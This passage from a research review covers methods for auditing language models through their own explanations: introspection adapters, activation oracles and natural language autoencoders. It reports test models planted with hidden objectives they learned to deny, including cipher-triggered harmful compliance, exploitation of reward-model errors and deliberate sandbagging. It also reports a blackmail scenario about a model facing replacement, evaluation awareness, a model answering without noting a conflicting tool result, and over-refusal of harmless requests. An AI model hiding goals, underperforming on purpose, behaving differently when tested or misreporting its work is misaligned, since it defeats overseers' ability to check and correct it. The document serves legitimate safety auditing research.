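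### Clearer rules or easier tests

Refusals are harder to score because no formula can tell whether a response follows a rule written in English. The team used eight copies of the same Llama model as judges, with different instructions about ethics. One judge favoured good consequences, for example, and another favoured duties. The researchers hoped that the judges would disagree about vague rules and so give them lower scores. Vague rules were a concern because models in naive versions of the training often ended up giving "be safe" as their rule for everything.

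Explanation training raised the jury's scores even for the two categories of request that the researchers had left out of training. To check whether Llama's rules were useful to an outsider, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predict whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. Without the rules, Gemini was right about 73% of the time. The rules Llama gave before training made the predictions slightly worse, while the rules Llama gave after training removed 81% of the errors Gemini made without rules, which implies an accuracy of about 95%.

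In another test, the auditor read a rule and wrote requests that Llama should refuse or accept if the rule was accurate. Before explanation training, Llama refused only 36% of the requests it should have refused according to its rules. Afterwards, it refused 92%, and it still accepted 99% of those it should have accepted.

However, the 36% and 92% figures come from different requests, because the auditor wrote new ones to fit the new rules. One original rule prohibited content that promotes discrimination, a category with many debatable cases. After training, the rules often named extreme harms instead. For requests about existential risk, Llama now said that it would not explain how to create a deadly pandemic, and the auditor tested this by asking how to engineer a highly lethal virus, which most safety-trained models would refuse to explain. Some of the rise to 92% may therefore come from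 easier tests. The 400 borderline requests are better evidence, since they did not depend on the rules.

The new rules can also be accurate but uninformative about the subject. When asked how it handles requests about human control over AI, the trained model gave the rule that it would not provide instructions for hacking credit card systems or methods of suicide. An auditor could correctly infer that Llama will comply with nearly all requests about AI control, but not whether it would refuse any of them.

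### Changing the behaviour instead

A model can also become more consistent by changing what it does. A user asked Llama to look through university applications for signs that candidates from minority backgrounds might struggle with the programme's "traditional values". Before training, Llama offered to help, although its rule prohibited discriminatory content. After explanation training, it still offered some help, and its rule had narrowed to allow this. After behaviour training, it refused. The jury gave both trained versions full marks for consistency, although only the explanation-trained one had changed its description to fit what it was already doing.

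The table compares the versions on the 400 borderline requests (first column) and on the requests written to fit each rule (second column).

| Training | Share of the auditor's errors removed by the rules | Requests refused when the rule predicted refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | −9% | 36% |
| Explanations only | 81% | 92% |
| Explanations and behaviour | 66% | 91% |
| Behaviour only | −29% | 62% |

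Behaviour training made the model safer but did not make the rules more informative. On a standard test of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 15.0%, though the model also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Pres and colleagues suggest that following vague rules pushed the model towards the behaviour of a typical well-behaved assistant. Even without the rules, the auditor could predict this behaviour better than before (78.5% of the time), so the rules had less to add. A developer may well want this change in behaviour, but it is not evidence that the model has learned to describe itself.

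The training also needs both requests that the model refuses and requests that it complies with. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly every training request, so a vague rule about refusals could score as well as a precise one. Its jury scores improved, but its rules helped the auditor very little.

### From everyday prompts to planted hints

CHIVE's experiments on real conversations made it possible to leave a whole task out of training. *Would this change your answer?* showed a model one of its own responses and a proposed edit to the prompt, and trained it to predict, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour. The paper then tested the model in the hint setting, which the training had not targeted.

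Some hints were a user's opinion about who was to blame in a dispute described on Reddit, and others were remarks added to exam questions, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint. Half of the comparison used cases where the hint had changed the answer, and the other half used cases where the hint recommended the answer the model would have given anyway.

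Both models in the study, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, improved substantially and came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. Their training conversations came mainly from WildChat, but they also improved on CHIVE investigations of conversations from PETRI, an automated tool that tests models for risky behaviour. The team knew of no earlier case in which training a model to report the causes of its behaviour had transferred to a completely held-out setting.

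Opus investigated Qwen3-8B, so the smaller model could have picked up some of Opus's skill from the edits Opus chose. This is less of a worry for the larger Qwen, which investigated itself. In both cases, the labels came from running the edits, so they did not depend on the investigator's opinion.

It is less clear that the models learned anything about themselves. Opus had not been trained on their behaviour, and a good reader can often work out the effect of a hint from the question. The hint probably mattered if the professor recommends a wrong answer and the model gives it, but if the professor is right, the model might well have given the same answer without the hint. The training may have taught the models to judge such cases better, which would also fit the team's failure to find privileged access.

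### From yes-or-no answers to open explanations

The same investigations produced written reports on the causes of each behaviour, and the team also trained models to write these reports. In the hint setting, the team asked the models why they had given their answers and checked whether they named the hint when it had made a difference. The larger Qwen's accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus. Qwen3-8B did not improve.

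On new CHIVE investigations, the trained explanations helped only the weaker predictors. The explanations often described specific edits confidently but got their effects wrong. A strong predictor already does well from the conversation alone, so relying on a wrong explanation can reduce its accuracy more.

Yes-or-no prediction probably transferred better for two reasons. A question about an edit already identifies what to examine. The training labels were also more reliable, because researchers had measured the effect of each edit, while the written reports were only an investigator's interpretation. A model trained on such reports can learn their confident style without learning to find causes.

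This is a problem for auditing, because only an open question can turn up a cause that nobody had suspected.

Transfer in the opposite direction, from hints to more general questions, looks harder. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to mention a cue in their written reasoning only when it had mattered. *Would this change your answer?* reports that the method gained 35 percentage points in the hint setting but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it makes sense that varied training would transfer to hints better than training on hints would transfer to other tasks. A good result in the hint setting is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will explain itself elsewhere.

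### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

Training can also change the behaviour that a model is learning to describe, in which case the labels describe an older version of the model. *Introspective Coupling* tested whether a trained model's explanations fit the old behaviour or the new.

The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on exam questions with and without a hint. From the two answers they made a label, such as "The response would change to B", for what would happen if the hint were gone. They trained the model on these labels, with a penalty for moving away from its original answers:

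loss = explanation error + λ · change in behaviour

Some answers changed anyway. During training, the model's behaviour matched the original on about 86% of questions with the penalty and 54% without it.

The next test used new questions on which the old and new behaviour called for different explanations. With the penalty, the model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better 79% of the time, even though every training label had described the old behaviour. The figure was 82% for judgements about Reddit disputes and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

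To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to describe, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen on labels from the changed model. The copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, less often than the changed model explained itself.

The researchers suspect that the model uses the same internal computation for its answer and its explanation. They tested this by copying activations from one prompt to another at different layers and positions, and measuring how far each copy shifted the answer and the explanation. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.20 before training, 0.53 after training without the penalty, and 0.89 after training with it. This is some evidence of a shared mechanism, although a similar test using the model's answers without the hint gave mixed results.

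### The 70% threshold

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested how accurate the labels have to be. At every training step, they made new labels so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were randomly wrong. When at least 70% of the labels matched, the explanations fitted the model's current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or below, their accuracy fell sharply.

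This threshold comes from one model on one task, and other results in the study do not fit it well. Higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, moved the model's behaviour further from the labels but strengthened the explanations' preference for the new behaviour. Some forms of training that adjust far fewer parameters changed the behaviour less than full training did, yet the preference was absent. The researchers acknowledge that agreement with the labels can't fully explain the results.

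### New behaviour, familiar questions

The model could also explain behaviour that it had learned without any explanations. The researchers wrote nonsense questions, such as one about the "Lomar schema for cataloging pseudoalloy microphases", and trained Qwen to give arbitrary answers to them. They trained it on explanations only for ordinary exam questions. When they added hints to the nonsense questions, the model correctly explained the hints' effect 90.5% of the time.

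It was also right on 79.8% of nonsense questions it had never seen. It nearly always followed the hint on these, so predicting a change was often easy. But it also had to name the answer it would have given without the hint. Those answers were spread almost evenly over four options, so always naming the same option would have been right only about a quarter of the time.

The subject was new, but the model still had to predict the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question. *Introspective Coupling* trained and tested each model on a single task of this kind, so the study does not show that a model trained on the hint task could explain its refusals.

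Results were less encouraging in *Strangers to Themselves*, where Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record transferred poorly and changed the behaviour the model was meant to describe. The studies found that learning to explain can change behaviour, but only *Introspective Coupling* included a penalty to limit this.

They also tested different kinds of self-knowledge. Self-simulation could have helped Qwen with the hints, in which case its explanations would follow any change in its behaviour. It would help much less with the general rates of misbehaviour that Blandfort and Pawar asked about. So a developer might reasonably expect a model's explanations of individual answers to stay accurate after further training, but its general description of itself could still be badly out of date.

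### Explanations and other models

Some methods also carry over to models they were not trained on. An NLA trained on one model can describe fine-tuned copies of that model. In the earlier experiment, for example, one NLA gave different answers for copies with different secret words. For a less closely related model, researchers might need a new NLA or a conversion like Belinda Li and colleagues used. Introspection adapters are a related method for getting fine-tuned models to report what they have learned.

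Another experiment in *Introspective Coupling* replaced Qwen's training labels with labels that described Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two sets agreed on only 53% of questions. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Qwen's answers stayed close to its original ones, so only about half of the labels can have been right about it throughout training, well below the 70% threshold from the other experiment. Randomly wrong labels may do more damage than labels from a model that behaves differently but sensibly.

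Pal and colleagues reported in January 2026 that one model's explanation can lead other models to the same answer. They treat this as a kind of generalisation, but it differs from the kinds above because an explanation can have this effect without being about the model that wrote it. Suppose a model answers a multiplication question with option C because a hint pointed to C, then explains that 17 × 6 = 102. Other models that read the explanation will probably choose C too, because the arithmetic is right. But the explanation gives them no reason to expect the first model to answer differently without the hint.

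## Audits of models with planted behaviours and of released models

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what its explanations of itself should mention. If they train a model to downplay fire risks, for example, they can mark its explanations right or wrong and count the behaviours it describes but does not have.

Researchers who plant a behaviour know what they trained the model to do, but usually not which computation produces it, so the test is better at showing that a report is behaviourally grounded than that it is faithful. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because training on a narrow subject can leave clear traces in a model's activations. To reduce this problem, the secret-word models that Karvonen and colleagues tested were trained on data that was 90% ordinary chat.

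### One adapter for many models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used planted behaviours for training as well as testing. They made nearly 600 copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gave each copy a known behaviour. One copy brought up tidal pools in any context, for example, and another introduced errors only when someone asked it to fix spelling. They then trained a single *introspection adapter*, a small set of extra weights that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour:

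loss(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

Here M is the original model, Δᵢ is the change that planted behaviour i, and A is the adapter. The question x might be whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and y is the correct description. Training changes only A. The same A has to elicit a different description from each copy, so memorising one description would not help, and the model has to get the information from Δᵢ.

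In a second stage, they tried to reduce invented reports. They ran the adapter on copies left out of the first stage, and a judge scored each report from 1 to 10. They then trained the adapter to prefer reports that scored at least 7 over reports that scored at least two points lower.

The adapter may only draw out information the models already have. On the smaller Qwen3-14B, adding one learned vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim this is privileged access in Binder's sense, since showing that would require a comparison with an outside model.

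### Models unlike the training copies

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models for comparing auditing methods. Each model has one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as covertly furthering Russia's geopolitical interests, and has learned not to admit it. Another language model, the investigating agent, questions the target with the help of a tool and then submits ten guesses at the behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right.

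Agents with the introspection adapter succeeded in 59% of runs. The next-best method, which did not use the model's internals, reached 53%, and activation oracles reached 44%. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. The judge of these descriptions was lenient, since its instructions would count "I have issues with response length" as correct for a model that gives overly long answers.

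Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally in plain text. The adapter was not trained on any encrypted text. Another model condensed the reports into five guesses, which included the hidden behaviour 57.8% of the time, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The reports mentioned that the model no longer refused harmful requests, but they did not mention the cipher, so an auditor would not learn which inputs trigger the behaviour.

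A third target had 52 behaviours that all served one hidden objective, to get high scores from a reward model (a model that grades responses during training). With the adapter, the target admitted to 16 of the behaviours, up from two without it, but never stated the objective.

All these behaviours came from fine-tuning a model on which the adapter had already been trained. A developer also needs to find behaviours that were in the model before the adapter was trained. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues trained new adapters on copies of two AuditBench models, without training the adapters to report the AuditBench behaviours. The models reported these behaviours in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours after the adapter's training. Without an adapter, both models always denied the behaviours.

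### Reports of behaviours that do not exist

When a model has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, the adapter tends to produce false reports. Shenoy and colleagues saw this especially with the original Llama model, where many reports described behaviours planted in other copies.

AISI built two models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform, and ten earlier methods failed to detect them reliably. With an adapter trained on other sandbaggers, these two models claimed to sandbag in 33.0% of responses. AuditBench models, which do not sandbag, falsely made the same claim in 15.8%.

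A claim of sandbagging is therefore about twice as likely from a sandbagger as from another model (33.0/15.8 ≈ 2.1). If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model sandbags, one such claim should raise that to only about 19%. Asking again adds less evidence than it seems to, because a model that invents the claim once may well repeat it. The comparison also lacks a harmless model, since every AuditBench model has something wrong with it.

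The details in the reports were mostly wrong. A typical response was "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included." The sandbaggers in the adapter's training had such passwords, but these two models did not. The adapter seems to have detected something like sandbagging and described it using the closest example from its training, though Shenoy and colleagues caution that it may have picked up an unrelated similarity between the models.

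The mix of training examples also affects reports of real behaviours. When training included many harmless role-plays, reports of one group of AuditBench behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapter had learned to expect harmless answers.

### Secrets that are not in the text

Activation oracles have also recovered planted information without any training on fine-tuned models. On the secret-word test, the oracle in Karvonen's study named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word never appears in the prompt, so the oracle could not have found it by reconstructing the prompt.

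In another test, models received an extra instruction in an encoded form and followed it without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Some methods that only prompt the models did better than the oracle, because they could get the models to reveal the instruction.

Karvonen and colleagues also looked for tendencies in models they had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or risky advice about extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chat. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the oracle the difference. The oracle could often name the subject of the bad advice and did about as well as a specialised method, although it had never seen such differences in training.

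These tests relied on the model from before the fine-tuning, and oracles may do worse without it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that an oracle trained on activations from a model with a hidden word can develop a blind spot for that word. In a separate experiment with two planted quirks, oracles built from models that already had the quirks rarely identified them. A released model may have no earlier version known to be free of the behaviour.

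### Finding the objective behind the quirks

The model with 52 behaviours was an open copy of one that Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the original as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips, among dozens of other odd behaviours. Anthropic first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, and then trained it to act on 47 of them and hide the reason. An auditor succeeds by discovering that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models.

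Human teams and AI agents had found the hidden objective in earlier audits. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, three of four human teams found it using several methods, including searching the training data. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, single agents found it 13% of the time, and this rose to 42% when many agents pooled their findings.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the audit without the training data. They trained an NLA on general text that contained nothing about the Oxford study, and gave it to an agent that could also talk to the model. In a typical successful run, the agent asked the model for a recipe, got one containing chocolate, and found NLA descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, agents with NLAs succeeded 12–15% of the time, four to five times as often as the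 baselines. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier 13% because the agents and tools were different.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained some knowledge of the invented study, and it might have mentioned reward models from memory rather than because of the activations. NLAs trained at a later layer often named individual biases but never reward models, which is some evidence that the content of the activation mattered. A more direct check would be to give the same NLA activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still mentioned reward models.

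The NLA mainly helped agents connect the quirks. Agents with NLAs did not find significantly more of them. The NLA's value also depended on which training data the agents could search. When they had only the first-stage documents, which included those about the Oxford study, they often found the answer almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. When they had all the training data, they searched mainly the later stages, and the NLA raised their success rate.

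### Where the same tools fail

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about released oracles for Qwen3 models. Its main experiments ruled out *text inversion*, in which an oracle recovers the words near an activation and infers its answer from them. The table gives results from these experiments and three easier tests, using figures from a blog post about the work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*.

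| What the oracle had to work out | Oracle's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The coming answer to a sum | "10" and "12" came up for every problem | True answers included −8369 and 138 |
| Whether the user's opinion had changed the answer | 0.60 | 0.5 is chance |
| Whether the problem lacked information | Same verdict for 53 of 54 matched pairs | The verdicts should have differed |
| Type of change in reasoning, from four options | 66% correct | 47% from the text alone |
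| The preceding tokens | 45% match | 19.5% from the text alone |
| The following tokens | 38% match | 29.8% from the text alone |

In the missing-information test, the researchers paired identical phrases, such as "No, because it's a", from the model's reasoning about a complete problem and an incomplete one. The oracle hardly ever responded to the difference between the problems, and it never identified the missing fact. It also reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems.

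Some of the study's samples are small. The score of 0.60 comes from ten prompts with a user's opinion and ten without, so an oracle could easily have reached it by guessing. The 66% comes from 15 questions, of which the oracle got ten right and the text-only reader seven.

Another experiment examined why a model changes its mind partway through its reasoning. In one case, Qwen checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the oracle correctly named this as the subject. The researchers then rewrote the reasoning so that Qwen checked the last digit instead, but kept the words at the tested position the same. The oracle changed its answer to match, but the phrase "units digit" appeared just before those words. Whenever the oracle updated correctly, it repeated a keyword from the text immediately before the tested position.

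Researchers have run a similar test on NLAs to see whether they reveal arithmetic that a model does in a single pass, without writing out any working. They gave three open models about 900 school competition problems, asked for immediate answers, and read the NLA description at the last token before each answer. Gemma 3 27B solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. The description included Gemma's answer in 84% of these cases, but clearly singled it out from other numbers in only 42%. When Gemma was wrong, the description included the answer it gave 47% of the time and never singled it out.

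Descriptions that resembled a line of reasoning were rarer still, appearing before 16% of Gemma's correct answers and one of its 78 wrong ones. It is also hard to show that the reasoning was Gemma's, because when Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented descriptions from the problem statements alone, the best of ten let the reconstructor rebuild the activation as well as the real description did.

An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B produced much more fluent working, but it seemed to reach the right answer just as often when Qwen got the problem badly wrong. The oracle was probably recovering the problem from Qwen's activations and solving it on its own.

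### Distance from the training data

These results differ partly because some tests resemble the tool's training more closely than others. Shenoy and colleagues measured this effect most directly. On Qwen3-14B, an adapter trained on seven kinds of behaviour produced correct reports of new behaviours of the same kinds 64.4% of the time, compared with about 10% on AuditBench. With one kind of behaviour in training, the two rates were 20.5% and 1.9%. Training on more kinds of behaviour improved both rates, but the AuditBench rate stopped improving after five kinds.

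The oracle results follow a similar pattern. Oracles learn mainly by predicting nearby tokens, and they do well on tests of that skill. They also practise describing an assistant's standing instructions, and a secret word that shapes every reply is a little like one. Their training does not include reporting the result of a calculation that the model has not yet written down.

An NLA's reconstruction score depends on how different the texts are from one another, because the fraction of variance explained compares the NLA's error with how much the activations vary. Activations from unrelated texts vary a lot. In the invented example from earlier, the variation was 0.5 and the error 0.15, which gives a score of 0.7. Activations from versions of one maths problem that differ only in a price vary much less. If their variation were 0.1 and the error stayed at 0.15, the score would be −0.5, which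 is worse than always guessing the average. The researchers found that all three NLAs did worse than the average activation on variants of a problem about the price of soup. So an NLA can be precise enough to distinguish a history text from a recipe but too imprecise to track a single number.

Distance from the training data can't fully explain the failures, because the secret-word models were also unlike anything in the oracles' training. Some failures may occur because the chosen activation doesn't contain the information. Better training has not yet closed the gap. Bauer and colleagues improved the oracle recipe in four ways, including training on the model's own responses and feeding in activations from more layers, but describe the gains in capability as marginal.

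### Reading evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Developers auditing a released model cannot check their findings against a known answer, because nobody planted the behaviour they are looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, when they wanted to know whether the model suspected it was being tested but did not say so.

One safety test checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after it learns that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus declined and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The verbalizer could have described the activation accurately or made this up.

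The team couldn't observe what the model believed, so they changed things that should affect the belief and checked whether the NLA reading moved in the expected direction. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses, and a judge model flagged the transcript if it found a sign of evaluation awareness in any of them. On 186 descriptions that two of the researchers graded by hand, the judge agreed with them 97% of the time.

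The NLA reading flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts from real use, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

Next, they calculated the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and on a matched prompt that didn't, then added this difference to the activations or subtracted it from them as the model responded. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the NLA reading and subtracting it lowered the reading.

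Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The reading fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The 5% cut-off is less reliable than these consistent shifts. A single sign of awareness among 50 descriptions is enough to flag a transcript, so small errors add up. If the method wrongly found such a sign in one description in a thousand, independently, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, of transcripts with no awareness. Fifty coding transcripts are too few to measure the error rate well. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of that size would still produce two or fewer flags about one time in nine. The 26% reported for one coding benchmark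 is well above these error rates, but a result just over 5% may not be.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions. A reading of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test. The results also come from one large model, and Bai's team found that an NLA for the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B flagged almost none of their evaluation prompts.

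### The blackmail test

The NLA did poorly on the blackmail test, where the model said that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. This is the only evaluation where the model often voiced that suspicion, so it is the closest the study comes to a case with a known answer.

Sampling explains some of this. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the remark about a test was a small part of them. If the remark filled 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 60% of the time. Reading every token would avoid the problem, but an NLA writes around 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

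But the team also looked at tokens right next to the remarks, and the descriptions there didn't indicate awareness either. An NLA can therefore miss a suspicion even while the model is writing it down. This makes a low reading weak evidence that a model had no suspicion, which seriously limits its use to a developer who hopes to show that a test result reflects ordinary behaviour.

### A belief or a format

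Šekrst and Geld accept that the reading responds to the three changes, but they don't accept that it measures a belief. Tests differ from real conversations in many ways, including how artificial the prompt is and whether it is laid out like a benchmark. An activation that represented only the layout would give higher readings on tests, and lower readings after a realistic rewrite, even if the model had no belief about whether it was being tested.

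Some of the study's own examples may not show that a model knew it was being tested. The judge counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, although a model can recognise the format of a question without concluding that someone is testing it. The two flagged coding transcripts are also ambiguous, because evaluation was the subject of the conversation.

Changing the activations directly avoids part of the objection, since the prompt stays the same. However, the team added the difference at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have described only what they had added. This would show that it can read the idea of a test from an activation, but not that the idea was there before the team added it.

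A better experiment would separate the format from the belief. For example, the prompt could be a multiple-choice question from a student who explains that it is homework. If the reading stayed high, it would probably reflect the format rather than the belief.

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model that writes § when it recognises an evaluation. Whether it wrote the sign on a given prompt was moderately correlated with the original model remarking on a test question (0.42), but slightly negatively correlated with the original model suspecting the purpose of the request (−0.09). Researchers can also test a tool by checking whether it predicts the sign. The best of ten simple classifiers reached a median score of 0.661 over four datasets, where 0.5 is chance. The best of 22 readings from a tool that translates activations into likely words reached 0.717. Both did little better than chance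 on at least one of the datasets. Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs, which would be a useful next step.

### Checking a reading by other means

Without an answer key, researchers can look for supporting evidence from a method that doesn't depend on the verbalizer. In the sum discussed earlier, for example, the team rigged a tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported its own answer without mentioning that the tool had given a different one.

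The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then used its own answer. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more on its own.

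The graph is good evidence for the claim about the earlier calculation because it does not use the NLA's text. The descriptions also referred to deception at the token where Opus gave its answer. That claim is more important to an auditor, but features for the endings of numbers can't show whether the model regarded its answer as deceptive.

In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in a different language. In one example, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA descriptions had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The team guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and later found such examples in the data. A reading that leads to a surprising and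 correct prediction about the training data deserves much more trust than one that only sounds right.

Šekrst and Geld point out that such checks are available mainly for ordinary behaviour. Nobody can look up whether a released model believes it is being tested or has a secret aim, and those are the questions auditors most want to answer. Behavioural experiments can still test what a claim about such a belief or aim implies, but CHIVE found that these tools did not improve predictions of its experiments' results.

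Successful cases can't show how often a tool is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their successful cases to familiarise readers with NLAs. They also acknowledge weak points, such as that their experiment on rewards for even numbers appears not to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

The arithmetic test shows how misleading a single case can be. On one problem, Gemma's wrong answer was the smallest Carmichael number, a kind of number that can be mistaken for a prime. The NLA description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which seemed to explain the mistake. When the researchers edited this out of the description and used the edit to change Gemma's activations, Gemma gave the correct answer. But Claude Opus could guess the mistake without seeing the description, and a similar edit taken from a different problem also corrected the answer 17% of the time. Gemma gave 763 wrong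 answers in the full test, and the descriptions offered a convincing explanation for only two of them.
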